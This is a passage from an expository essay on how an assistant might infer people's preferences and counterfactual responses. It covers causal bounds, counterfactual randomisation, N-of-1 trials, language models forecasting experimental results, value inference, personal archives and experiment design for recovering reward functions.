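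Passive data can sometimes test monotonicity, the assumption that seeing the recommendation never stops anyone from opening the account. Suppose users normally decide for themselves whether to look at recommendations, and 70% of them open the account. Under monotonicity, showing everyone the recommendation couldn't lower this figure. But the experiment found 60%, so at least 10% of users must open the account only if they don't see the recommendation. If the normal figure were 50%, the data would be consistent with monotonicity but wouldn't prove it.

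Knowing more about users also helps narrow the ranges. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) shows how to calculate the tightest possible bounds from recorded traits. Suppose half the users are new customers, and the recommendation raises the share of them who open the account from 30% to 90%. Among the others, it lowers the share from 50% to 30%. The overall rates are still 40% without the recommendation and 60% with it, but applying the formula to each group and averaging the results gives narrower ranges. Between 30% and 50% of users open the account only with the recommendation, and between 10% and 30% only without it. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows that incomplete knowledge of what affects what can also narrow the ranges.

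Other assumptions would also produce a single answer, but a different one. *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) considers both monotonicity and the alternative assumption that the two responses are unrelated among people with the same recorded traits. With no recorded traits, the alternative implies that 60% × 60% = 36% of users open the account only because of the recommendation, instead of the 20% implied by monotonicity. Either assumption may be false, according to the paper. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) offers a way to separate such assumptions from what experiments can test, so that an analyst can change the assumption without changing any prediction about an experiment.

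### When passive data settles what an experiment cannot

Tian and Pearl give an example, with invented figures, where an experiment and passive data together answer a question about one person exactly. Mr A died after choosing to take a painkiller, and a court wants to know whether the drug killed him. In the passive data, half of all patients choose the drug.

| | Deaths per 1,000 people who took the drug | Deaths per 1,000 people who did not |
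|---|---|---|
| Researchers decided who took it | 16 | 14 |
| Patients decided for themselves | 2 | 28 |

The experiment shows that if nobody took the drug, 14 per 1,000 patients would die. When patients decide for themselves, half avoid the drug, and 28 per 1,000 of those die, which is 14 per 1,000 of all patients. These people account for every death expected if nobody took the drug. So none of the patients who chose the drug would have died without it, and it must have killed Mr A. Someone who used only the experiment and assumed monotonicity would have put the probability that the drug killed him at 12.5%.

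Mr B has avoided the drug and survived, and is now thinking of taking it. According to the data, his risk of dying from it is between 0.2% and 3.1%. That range describes what would have happened if he had taken the drug before, so using it as a prediction assumes that he will react now as he would have then. Tian and Pearl consider this assumption reasonable for physical traits but less so in economics, where circumstances change quickly. People's preferences can also change quickly.

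### Whether anyone was harmed

If the savings account is good for everyone who opens it, the recommendation harms the users it discourages from opening one. That could be anywhere from none to 40% of users, and the experiment can't show how many.

People disagree about whether this matters for the decision to recommend the account. On the *interventionist* view, only the overall results count, and the recommendation gets 20% more people to open the account with either mixture of users. On the *counterfactual* view, harm to one person can matter more than an equal benefit to another. If harm counts double, the recommendation scores 20 − 0 = 20 with the first mixture and 60 − 2 × 40 = −20 with the second. The right decision then depends on which mixture is the real one, which the experiment can't determine.

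*Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) objects that, when the outcome is death, the counterfactual approach will generally cause more people to die. For example, a treatment that saves 30% of patients and kills another 20% would fail a test that gives harm twice the weight of benefit, even though it reduces deaths by 10 percentage points.

In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) find a further problem when there are more than two options. They rank six possible outcomes of tuberculosis from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects) and compare three hypothetical treatments.

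| Treatment | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, for 1/6 of patients | 4, for 5/6 |
| Strong antibiotics | 2, for 1/2 | 5, for 1/2 |
| Weak antibiotics | 3, for 5/6 | 6, for 1/6 |

At least half of patients would do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half would do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. But at least two-thirds would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. A doctor who always switched to the option that helps at least as many patients as it harms could move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, then back to no treatment. Ranking treatments by their average outcome can't produce a cycle like this, and here all three average 3.5.

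These objections are persuasive when someone is choosing a general policy and can't tell in advance who will be harmed. But a user may reasonably want to know whether the app put her off, and she can't learn that from a policy based on averages.

### Which counterfactuals experiments can answer

Some questions about what people would have done otherwise do have exact answers. In the walking diary, the woman walked on half the days, and days with a walk that turned out well made up 40% of the total. On the days she stayed at home, how often would a walk have led to a good day? Call this q. If someone made her walk every day, the good days would consist of those 40% and a share q of the other half:

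P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.4 + 0.5q.

An experiment gives the left side. If it is 0.8, as in the world where walks cause good days, then q is 80%, and if it is 0.5, as in the world where free time causes both the walks and the good days, then q is 20%. So the assistant can learn about the days she chose not to walk, even though no one can go back and make her walk on them.

It still can't determine exactly what would have happened on a particular bad day at home. Tian and Pearl's bounds put the probability that a walk would have made that day good between 75% and 100% in the first world and between 0% and 25% in the second. These ranges don't overlap, so even an inexact answer could be enough for the assistant to decide what to advise.

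*What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2012) gives a general rule for when a counterfactual probability can be computed from a diagram of what affects what and the results of every possible experiment. It can be computed unless the question gives the same variable two conflicting values and hidden common causes link the things in the question that conflict. One person's responses with and without a recommendation always meet both conditions, because the same mood, knowledge and tastes affect both responses. The diary calculation still works because there are only two options. If the woman could also swim, the equation would contain two unknowns, one for days at home and one for days in the pool.

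The statistician Philip Dawid argued against using counterfactuals at all, because nobody can test them directly. Shpitser and Pearl reply that researchers need a theory of counterfactuals to tell the testable ones from the others. They also point out that every counterfactual is computable if all the relationships are linear, so someone with good reason to assume linearity can answer even an untestable question.

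### Recording what someone was about to do

An ordinary experiment that decides a person's action by coin flip loses useful information about what she would have chosen herself. In *Counterfactual Realizability*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) describe experiments that keep this information by recording the person's natural choice before randomising what she actually does. They call this *counterfactual randomisation*.

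In their example, a woman uses social media every evening on either her computer or her phone and wants to stay within a daily time limit she has set. She suspects that the company exploits her moods. Each evening, she writes down which device she feels like using, tosses a coin to decide which to use, and records whether she stayed within her limit. After enough evenings, she knows how well each device keeps her within her limit, both when she feels like using it and when she feels like using the other.

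| How she chooses a device | Evenings within her limit |
|---|---|
| Follows her inclination | 65% |
| Ignores it and tosses a coin | 70% |
| Uses the device that works best given her inclination | 75% |
| Also logs in on a random device first to see which adverts she gets | 80% |

She does best by doing the opposite of what she is inclined to do. Each device works on 70% of evenings if she always uses it. Each evening, following her inclination means using one device and defying it means using the other, so the success rates of these two policies must also add up to 140%. Following her inclination works on 65% of evenings, so defying it works on 75%. The adverts help further because they carry information about what the company is exploiting. These figures come from a model that Raghavan and Bareinboim constructed, so they show what the method could achieve and are not results from real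 users.

With only two devices, she could have calculated the 75% from her old habits and an ordinary experiment, as with the diary. Recording her inclinations also works when there are more options. But the 75% is an improvement only because she measures success by her own limit. An assistant that took her inclination to be what she really wanted would conclude that she should follow it. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* describes a related trade-off between getting the best results and leaving people free to act on their own intentions.

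The method requires an accurate record of the natural choice. In another example, from *Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward* (2022), a computer in a steering wheel senses which way the driver turns and sometimes sends the car the other way. The computer has to sense the turn correctly and act before the road changes. With the social media user, writing down an inclination could change it.

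Raghavan and Bareinboim also worked out the limits of such experiments, assuming that each person can go through each causal process only once because she may have changed by the second time. Under that assumption, even an experiment with the finest possible control can sample a counterfactual distribution only if nothing in the question, or among its causes, would have to happen under two different conditions. For example, a college that uses separate systems to screen applicants for admission and for scholarships can send the same application to each system under a different name and observe both decisions. But no experiment can sample one person's responses both with and without a recommendation.

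Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026) later proved in *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* that calculation can't overcome this limit. If a distribution can't be sampled even in principle, researchers can't work it out from any combination of distributions that can be, unless they assume more than a diagram of what affects what. Experiments therefore can't, in general, show whether a recommendation changed a particular person's mind.

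The additional data can still improve decisions. In a simulated addiction programme, Raghavan and Bareinboim assigned different benefits to counselling people depending on whether they would recover only with it, only without it, either way or not at all. Ordinary data showed only that the average benefit of counselling everyone was between −1.3 and 1.6, so it wasn't clear whether to offer it. The researchers then separated people by whether they would normally have received counselling.

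| Group | Estimated average benefit of counselling |
|---|---|
| Would normally have received it | −2.5 to −0.1 |
| Would not normally have received it | 5.7 to 11.6 |

The programme should therefore counsel exactly the people it would normally have left out. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, develop ways for a learner to work out which such actions are worth trying. They stress that an experiment may be impossible to run even if the counterfactual can be defined mathematically.

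### Repeated trials on one person

Another approach is to run an experiment on one person many times, which medical researchers call an *N-of-1 trial*. Suppose an assistant recommends a documentary on randomly chosen evenings, and the woman watches one on 60% of evenings with a recommendation and 40% without. These figures describe her alone, so the assistant no longer has to treat her as an average user.

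Piccininni, Stensrud and colleagues (2024), in *Causal inference for N-of-1 trials*, set out what such a trial assumes. In their simplest model, her choice on evening k is

Yₖ = f(Aₖ, U, εₖ),

where Aₖ says whether the assistant made a recommendation, U stands for her lasting characteristics and εₖ for the circumstances of that evening. The function f never changes, and the circumstances vary independently from one evening to the next. Earlier recommendations and choices don't appear in the formula, so they can't affect what she does tonight. Under these conditions, the difference between the two percentages is an unbiased estimate of the average effect on her. Piccininni and colleagues also analyse trials with trends and lasting effects, but these require further assumptions about how the past influences the present. Randomising the order of the evenings doesn't make such influences disappear.

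A treatment's effects on later trials are easier to account for if it wears off. *Instrumental Variable Approach to Estimating Individual Causal Effects in N-of-1 Trials* (2023) studies how alcohol affects people's heart rhythm. It assumes that a drink can affect the next day but no later ones, since the body usually eliminates alcohol within 12 hours. Advice doesn't wear off so predictably. If the assistant explains why a documentary is worth watching, she may remember the explanation on evenings when it says nothing. Repeated trials are therefore better suited to reminders and layouts than to arguments that may permanently change her mind.

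Even a perfect trial gives an average over her evenings, so it can't show whether the recommendation made the difference last Tuesday. The 60% and 40% now describe one person, but the earlier bounds still apply. On between 20% and 60% of evenings, she would watch the documentary only if it was recommended.

The range narrows if she responds consistently. If she watched on 95% of evenings with a recommendation and 5% of evenings without one, the recommendation would be decisive on between 90% and 95% of evenings. Repeated trials could also reveal the banking app's mix of users, if those users were consistent and the app could repeat a similar choice without changing them.

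### What people would want if fully informed

Some questions about informed preferences are no harder to answer than those about the savings account. Suppose 90% of patients agree to an operation after a short conversation and 60% agree after reading a detailed account of its risks. Then between 30% and 40% would agree after the conversation but refuse after reading the account. That range is narrow enough to be useful, and the question is clear because it is about a particular document.

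Asking what a patient would choose if she were *fully informed* is different, because this doesn't specify an intervention. She could read statistics about the risks, talk to someone who regrets the operation, or talk to someone who regrets refusing it, and she could do all three in any order. She might agree to the operation if she read the statistics before one of these conversations, but refuse if she had the same conversation first. It would then be unclear which choice was her informed preference. An experiment could estimate how often each order leads patients to agree, but it couldn't determine which order counts as informing them properly.

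More information doesn't always help. Derek might have to live as a poet to know fully what that is like, and in Carroll and colleagues' example, doing so makes him hate poetry. His "fully informed" preference would then be that of someone the information had changed. An assistant would have to decide whether he had discovered what he really wanted or had come to want something else.

It also matters whom the informed person is choosing for. A traveller who knew every street in a city wouldn't want a map for herself, but she would want her actual self to have one. An assistant that followed what she would want for her informed self would take the map away. Asking what the informed self would want for the actual person avoids this mistake, but someone still has to decide what information the informed self has and which errors in her reasoning to correct. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem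 applies here too, since behaviour alone doesn't show which of her choices are errors.

Experiments can still show how much the definition matters. If several reasonable ways of informing patients lead to the same choices, the assistant can act without deciding which way is best. If they lead to different choices, someone has to decide which is best before there is a single informed preference to learn.

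## What written text adds to observed behaviour

The walking diary contains two entries a day and no sentences. Suppose the woman had also written about her walks, and the assistant could read these remarks:

- "I can't stand the walk itself, but I love being fit."
- "I'd swim every day if there were a pool nearby."
- "I should have gone out on Tuesday."
- "My sister stayed for 30 days and dragged me out every morning, busy or not."

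If she really hates the walk and loves being fit, the assistant has learned something that no record of her walks could show, because a woman who enjoys walking and doesn't care about fitness would walk just as often. Her remark about swimming concerns an option she has never had. When she regrets Tuesday, she is comparing it with a day that never happened, though she can only guess how the walk would have gone.

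The sister's visit was an intervention. If walks cause good days, about 24 of the 30 days should have been good, and if free time causes both the walks and the good days, about 15 should have been. A diary with 24 good days is more than 300 times as likely in the first case. This assumes that the sister didn't choose the dates for a related reason. If she came during a holiday, when every day was free, we would expect about 26 good days from free time alone, and the visit would do little to distinguish the two explanations.

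The causal hierarchy theorem applies to records of a system in which nobody intervened. Most large collections of text, however, include people's accounts of what happened when they changed something. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that the results in a scientific paper are still experimental data for someone who only reads the paper. They add that language models are also trained on more everyday reports of interventions, such as descriptions of how someone fixed a bug. An entirely passive learner can therefore still get experimental data from other people's reports.

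### Learning how to experiment from other people's experiments

Lampinen and colleagues asked whether a passive learner could also learn to experiment. They start with an expert who sets each variable in a system in turn, sees what changes, and uses the results to reach a goal. A learner can easily copy the experiments because they follow a fixed routine. Carrying out that routine on a new system gives the learner all the information it needs about what causes what there. It then only has to use that information well, which it can in principle also learn by imitation.

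They tested this with a different network of five variables, A to E, in each episode. An agent had five steps to set variables and watch the effects, and then the researchers told it which variable to raise as high as possible. The agent had learned only by copying an expert's recorded actions. In those records, D never affected E, directly or indirectly, though a common cause could make the two correlate.

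In the test, D was the strongest influence on E. The agent discovered this from its own experiments and came close to the best possible score. Its actions were closer to the best strategy than to shortcuts such as changing whichever variable correlated most with E. In a version with ten variables and a cue showing which five mattered, it learned to experiment on just those five, even in combinations it had never seen. But observing the new network during the test was not enough, and the agent had to intervene.

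Explanations helped in a harder task, where agents saw pictures of objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. In each episode, one of these features determined which object earned a reward, and the agent could alter objects to identify that feature. Agents learned to do this more readily when they also had to predict sentences explaining the results.

The researchers then trained agents on data in which the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so the rewards could not show which feature mattered. When the unique features later belonged to different objects, each agent chose by the feature described in the explanations it had learned to predict, whether shape or texture. A wrong explanation would therefore have led the agents to choose by the wrong feature.

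Lampinen and colleagues also gave a text version of the experimenting task to Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict the next word. After four worked examples in which colour or shape mattered, for instance, it could solve episodes in which texture mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. Current models are far more capable, so they may need less help.

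These systems were small and simple, and the expert they learned from made almost no mistakes. Lampinen and colleagues expect active training to produce more robust strategies in general. The agents also received a clear goal or reward, so they didn't have to work out what a person wanted. Passive training can teach a system which intervention to make. For example, an assistant could learn from economics papers that offering the two walkers a pill that keeps them fit would show which of them enjoys walking, but it would still have to offer the pill to find out.

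### Predicting experiments that nobody has reported yet

For many questions, somebody has already run a similar experiment. A model that has read enough such experiments might predict the result of a new one without anyone running it. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, tested this with studies whose plans were public before their results. The models read each plan and forecast the effect sizes. The table covers 862 forecasts for 21 papers that first appeared in May 2026 or later, after the end of the training data for the newest model, GPT-6 Astra.

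| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Always predict no effect | 0.040 |
| Predict the average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

Half of Astra's forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect, compared with 0.082 for forecasts based on the average of the other papers. Some of the error comes from chance variation in the experiments. For the papers where Vivalt could subtract this variation, Astra's error was less than half that of the average-based forecasts. The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also fairly accurate. For five of the six models Vivalt tested, between 75% and 83% of the results fell within ranges meant to contain 80%.

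Memory seems unlikely to explain much of Astra's success at forecasting. The models had no internet access while forecasting, and Vivalt excluded papers whose findings had appeared earlier in talks, abstracts or news stories. The models reported recognising some results from the excluded papers but none from the rest. Astra also beat the average even without the ten papers it predicted best.

The sample favours predictable studies, because each one had a detailed plan and forecasts tended to be better when the plan was longer. Most of the questions Vivalt drafted from the plans were dropped, usually because no single published number answered them.

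In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (2026), Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 play the participants in 70 American survey experiments and compared its answers across conditions to predict the effects. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human judges. An earlier version by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85. The correlation remained high for studies that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended.

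But the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, as the economist Steve Bickley notes in a commentary on the study. An assistant could use such predictions to choose the better of two options, but not to decide whether either is worth doing. If a walk does a woman as much good as 40 minutes of free time, but the assistant thinks it does as much good as 80, it will wrongly advise her to take an hour-long walk. Bickley also reports that the model was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican participants.

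Models seem to predict interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another, less well than main effects. In a study described in *The AI interviewer*, GPT-4 stood in for the participants in 154 psychology experiments and reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. An assistant has to predict interactions to tell whether advice that helps most people will help its user. In another study, GPT-4 predicted about 78% of the outcomes of published field experiments, but *Simulating Public Opinion* notes that it did worse on studies of gender and on those outside Western countries. Both studies used an old model, so newer ones may do better.

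A model can also imitate people's answers convincingly without knowing what would change them. According to TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions* (2026), GPT-4 predicted the overall pattern of people's answers before anyone had answered, so it can't have memorised them. But realistic answers don't show that a model can predict the effects of an intervention, as the title of *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects in social science experiments* (2026) states. For example, a simulated woman could fill in the walking diary perfectly whether or not walks did her any good.

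Training on experiments helps models predict how people will answer in new ones. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. In studies it had not seen, its predicted answers were 26% closer to the real distribution than those of the same model without this training.

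### Predicting one person

An assistant also needs to know how its user differs from other people. In the latest version of *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to Claude Opus 5.5. The model then predicted each person's answers to a long-running survey of attitudes on subjects such as politics, religion and family. The researchers removed test questions that overlapped with the interview.

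| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| The person's demographics | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the person's answers to other survey questions | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Using what people said about themselves closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of predictions based on demographics and people's own consistency. It didn't help predict how they would behave in games played for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. In these games, the average error was 0.29 with the interview and survey answers and 0.27 with demographics alone. People's own choices differed by 0.21 when they played again two weeks later. The simulated people's choices were also closer than real people's to those that would earn the most money.

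This suggests that people's accounts of themselves are a better guide to what they will say than to what they will do. But the games differ from the survey in more than the money, so the experiment doesn't show that real stakes caused the difference.

Predictions for individuals also get worse when the questions are less familiar. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built a simulation of each participant from their answers to more than 500 questions. They ran 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms and sharing news articles, and compared people's responses with those of their simulations. In the table, accuracy is 100% minus the average gap between a person's response and their simulation's, as a percentage of the scale. The correlation measures how well the simulations captured differences between people.

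| What the simulation knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, with responses chosen at random | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| Nothing, with responses from a language model | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.20 |

Nearly all the model's improvement over random responses came from general knowledge about people. The 500 answers helped it rank people a little better but made no significant difference to its accuracy. The results may differ from those of Park and colleagues because the situations were newer, the model was different or there was no interview. Better models may narrow the difference. But an assistant that predicts most people's responses well can seem to know its user when it is relying mostly on general knowledge about people.

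### Inferring values from other values

Nobody writes down their attitude to everything that could happen. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) calls predicting the missing attitudes the *value generalisation problem*, and argues that it is easier than it looks. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom. He can infer this without any record of the cousin's behaviour around scorpions, because a scorpion threatens the cousin's health, which the cousin almost certainly values.

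Many values depend on others in this way. De Font-Reaulx writes the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ),

where r(o) is what o is worth in itself and the sum covers the outcomes xᵢ that it affects. For a single outcome x, the impact works out as

[V(x) − V(not x)] × [P(x | do(o)) − P(x | do(not o))].

The probabilities are the person's own beliefs. Suppose having flu is 100 units worse for Miriam than not having it, and she thinks a vaccine would lower her risk from 10% to 4%. The vaccine is then worth −100 × (0.04 − 0.10) = 6 units to her, even if she has never thought about getting one.

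De Font-Reaulx objects to the usual practice of recording how much someone values each outcome but not why. If an assistant concluded from Miriam's behaviour that she found vaccination rewarding, it might keep arranging flu vaccinations for her after flu had disappeared. Text often contains the reason, because people explain why they want things.

The argument is convincing for the scorpion, which threatens something nearly everyone values and offers almost nothing in return. De Font-Reaulx also applies it to unprecedented catastrophes, where it should work for the same reason. It is less helpful when values conflict. Suppose a new device would halve Miriam's risk of flu but send her health data to her employer. If she values the lower risk at 5 and the lost privacy at 4, she will want the device. If she values the lost privacy at 6, she won't. An assistant that knows only that she values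 both health and privacy can't tell whether she will want it.

The term r(o) is also a problem. If Miriam's dislike of injections has a value of −8, the vaccine's value to her falls from 6 to −2, and her attitude to flu would not reveal this. Inferring her values from her actions is even harder, because she may get vaccinated to avoid flu, to satisfy her employer or to reassure her mother, just as the two walkers may walk for different reasons. The structure de Font-Reaulx describes narrows the possibilities, but the assistant still needs to know her beliefs, how much she values the outcomes, and whether she cares about anything it has overlooked.

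### What people leave out and get wrong

People don't write about everything they try. Suppose 1,000 people take up daily walks for a month, and 300 feel better at the end, as they would have without the walks. If half of those who feel better post about it online, but only 5% of the others do, there will be 150 posts reporting success and 35 reporting failure. Someone who counted the posts would conclude that walks had worked for 81% of people. Scientific journals can create a similar distortion by favouring striking results, though Vivalt notes that randomised trials may have reduced it in her sample.

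Some people also write much less than others, or write where their text won't reach a model. Bickley warns that simulated respondents may be especially unreliable for marginalised communities, people with little online presence and new issues. Adding detail about a person doesn't necessarily correct the resulting bias. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, found that richer descriptions of people made their simulated answers more progressive than their real ones.

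People can sincerely give mistaken reasons for their choices, which psychologists call *confabulation*. A shopper who picks the jam at eye level may say she chose it because it looked less sweet. If she would have picked any jam on that shelf, an assistant that believed her would start buying her less sweet jam. Such mistakes can matter a lot. When Lampinen and colleagues trained agents on explanations, the agents' choices depended entirely on which feature the explanations mentioned. An assistant could check the shopper's explanation against her other purchases, but not if the less sweet jams were always at eye level.

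No text can report the effects of something that has never happened. The studies that Vivalt used were new, but researchers could describe each one in advance, and most tested familiar kinds of treatment. A model can make a reasonable prediction about a slightly different reminder to save money because its training text describes many others. It has much less relevant text to draw on when a company releases a kind of AI companion that nobody has lived with, because people can only have predicted how they would feel about it.

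### What a personal archive can settle

An assistant that reads everything its user has ever written may still face these problems. Alpay and Alpay discuss a diarist who is getting to know the members of a church and could join it, decide not to join, or put off the decision. The diary describes enjoyable meals with missionaries but never mentions the diarist's preference about commitment. The diarist could have written exactly the same diary with a different preference, so another hundred entries about pleasant meals would not show which preference the diarist has.

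Alpay and Alpay propose that a system should recommend an action only if it is the single best option under every account of the diarist's preferences that fits the evidence. Otherwise, it should report that the question is unresolved. That report differs from advising the diarist to wait, because waiting is one of the three options and may be the wrong one.

Even a clear statement of what someone wants doesn't give an assistant permission to act on it. A diarist who writes "I should agree" may be thinking aloud, repeating a friend's advice or recording a mood. Alpay and Alpay therefore suggest keeping permissions separate from the archive, so that only a deliberate decision by the owner can change them. The owner must also be able to replace an old permission with a new one.

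They also want each record to show whether it is an observation, a quotation, a feeling, an interpretation, a stated preference or something an AI system wrote. Otherwise an assistant might write a doubtful summary of the diarist's motives, find it in the archive later and treat it as evidence. Five copies of the summary would be no stronger evidence than one. Training a model on the archive makes this harder to control, because training rewards the model for predicting the text, whoever wrote it.

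In a small test with invented cases, a language model answered 45 of 64 questions correctly when it saw only the original records. When the researchers added five copies of a summary that contradicted the records, it answered 32 correctly, the score expected from guessing, even though the summaries were labelled as an assistant's work. Removing the summaries before the model saw them restored the original result. The model was tiny by current standards and often changed its answer when the researchers swapped the order of the options, so larger models may handle labels better. The test also did not involve training a model on a real archive.

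### Text and the planner problem

Writing is behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to it too. If the chess player writes "I missed the bishop again" after a defeat, she may have wanted to win and made a mistake, or she may have wanted to lose and to hide it.

Text changes which assumptions an observer needs. Someone who sees only a chess player's moves has to make assumptions about each kind of mistake she might make, but someone who also reads her comments can start from the assumption that people usually mean what they write about their aims and mistakes. This assumption helps with chess, walks and vaccines alike, and it is modest, since most people already rely on it. Text also contains plenty of advice about when not to rely on it, such as with advertisements, polite refusals and people trying to impress someone.

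An observer can't use text alone to prove that people usually mean what they write, because any supporting statement would be more text. Text also doesn't settle disagreements about what counts as a mistake. A woman who buys a gym membership may write at home that she ought to exercise and at the gym that life is too short. An assistant can believe both statements and still not know which to act on.

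## How few chosen situations recover a reward function

An assistant that could offer the two walkers the pill that keeps them fit would soon tell them apart. Learning a whole reward function takes surprisingly few such changes if the learner can choose the situations and knows how the person plans.

Amin and Singh study a learner that puts someone in an environment, sees her full policy there, and then chooses another environment. They assume that she always chooses perfectly and that her rewards depend only on the state she is in.

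### Differences of unit and differences of substance

Some differences between reward functions, such as a constant added to every reward, are only differences in units and never affect what she does. Amin and Singh call this *representational* ambiguity and remove it by convention, rescaling the rewards so that the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1.

Two reward functions may differ even after rescaling but fit everything she has done so far. This is *experimental* ambiguity, and some experiment can always reduce it. Suppose the library is worth 0.3 under one candidate and 0.7 under another. The learner can let her choose between staying in the library and taking an even chance of the best or the worst state. She takes the gamble if the library is worth 0.3 and stays if it is worth 0.7. If the candidates differ on which state is best or worst, a choice between two states can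 separate them. The guarantees exclude someone who cares about nothing, because her behavior could match anyone's.

### Locating every reward with gambles

Amin and Singh's main algorithm assumes the learner can make any action lead to any state with any probability. It first finds the best and worst states through pairwise choices, then compares every other state with gambles between those two.

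Suppose a person's rewards for four places, unknown to the learner, are 12 for a café, 9 for a park, 5 for a library and 2 for a station. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, these rewards are 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0. In the first experiment, the learner pairs the park with the library and the café with the station, and the person can stay where she is or move to the other place in the pair. She prefers the park and the café. In the second experiment, the learner pairs the café with the park and the library with the station, and finds that the café is best and the station worst.

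From then on, she can either stay where she is forever or take a gamble that sends her permanently to the café with probability q and to the station otherwise. Both options last forever, so her discount rate affects them equally. She gambles if q is greater than the rescaled value of the place she is in. Each choice halves the range of possible values, and the learner searches for the values of the park and the library at the same time.

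| Experiment | Chance of the café offered in the park | Her choice | Park is worth | Chance of the café offered in the library | Her choice | Library is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | Stays | 0.5 to 1 | 50% | Gambles | 0 to 0.5 |
| 4 | 75% | Gambles | 0.5 to 0.75 | 25% | Stays | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 5 | 62.5% | Stays | 0.625 to 0.75 | 37.5% | Gambles | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 6 | 68.75% | Stays | 0.688 to 0.75 | 31.25% | Gambles | 0.25 to 0.313 |

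The midpoints of the final ranges are 0.72 and 0.28, so six experiments have placed both values to within 0.02.

With d states, each round of pairwise choices halves the number of candidates for the best state, so finding it takes log₂ d rounds. The losers of the first round can compete for worst state during the later rounds, which adds nothing to the count. After k rounds of gambles, each value lies in a range of width 2⁻ᵏ, and the midpoint is off by at most half of that. Getting every value to within ε therefore takes about log₂(1/(2ε)) rounds. The total is

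log₂ d + log₂(1/(2ε)) = log₂(d/(2ε)),

which is of order log(d/ε), the figure that Amin and Singh give. Doubling the number of states costs one more experiment, and so does halving the error. For 1,024 states and an error of 0.01, 16 experiments are enough.

The count is so low partly because each experiment reveals what she would do in every state. Those 16 experiments contain about 7,700 separate choices, so the method would be slow for a person who had to make them one at a time.

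### When the learner can only move walls

Few experimenters can put people in any environment they choose, so Amin and Singh also consider a learner that has to pick from a fixed list. Their greedy algorithm keeps track of all the reward functions that fit the behaviour observed so far, and picks the environment that would rule out the largest volume of them even if the person's behaviour there were as uninformative as possible.

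Running an experiment later never rules out more than running it earlier, so the greedy choice is nearly optimal. If the best possible strategy can guarantee ruling out a certain volume of reward functions with n experiments, the greedy algorithm comes within ε of that volume after n ln(V/ε) experiments, where V is the initial volume.

In one illustration, someone in a maze always heads for square x. She may care only about x, or she may also value square y, but less. Moving the walls can show which is true. If she goes to y when it is 4 steps away and x is 11, she must value y. With a discount factor of 0.8 per step, she must value it at least 0.8⁷ times as much as x, or about a fifth as much.

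Amin and Singh tested the algorithm on simulated mazes of 10 by 10 squares. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The table shows the largest error on any square, averaged over 20 simulations.

| How the learner chose mazes | Largest error |
|---|---|
| One maze, with the best maze and settings they found | More than 5 |
| 25 mazes, best method of random choice | 0.97 |
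| 16 mazes, greedy choice | 0.97 |
| 25 mazes, greedy choice | 0.27 |

An error of 0.97 is only slightly better than the error of exactly 1 that a learner would get by finding the square worth 10 and assigning 0 to every other square. Only the greedy method, after more rounds, measured the small rewards accurately enough to reliably distinguish them from zero. The random methods seemed to stop improving, perhaps because new random mazes kept testing the same things.

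### Two situations are enough for a noisy chooser

A noisy chooser's behavior reveals more about its rewards than a perfect chooser's, and Cao and colleagues prove that observing a noisy chooser in two well-chosen environments is typically enough to recover its reward function. In a single environment, their formula for the rewards leaves one free number v(s) for each state. A second environment gives another formula for the same rewards, with its own free numbers. Setting the two formulas equal produces one equation for each combination of state and action, which is usually more than enough to find all the free numbers.

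The two walkers show how this works. Let x be how much more a woman gets from a walk itself than from a rest, and f how much more she gets from a day on which she is fit. Fitness comes a day later, so if β = 1, the log odds that she walks are x + γf. She walks on 88% of days, which gives log odds of 2, so at γ = 0.9

x + 0.9f = 2.

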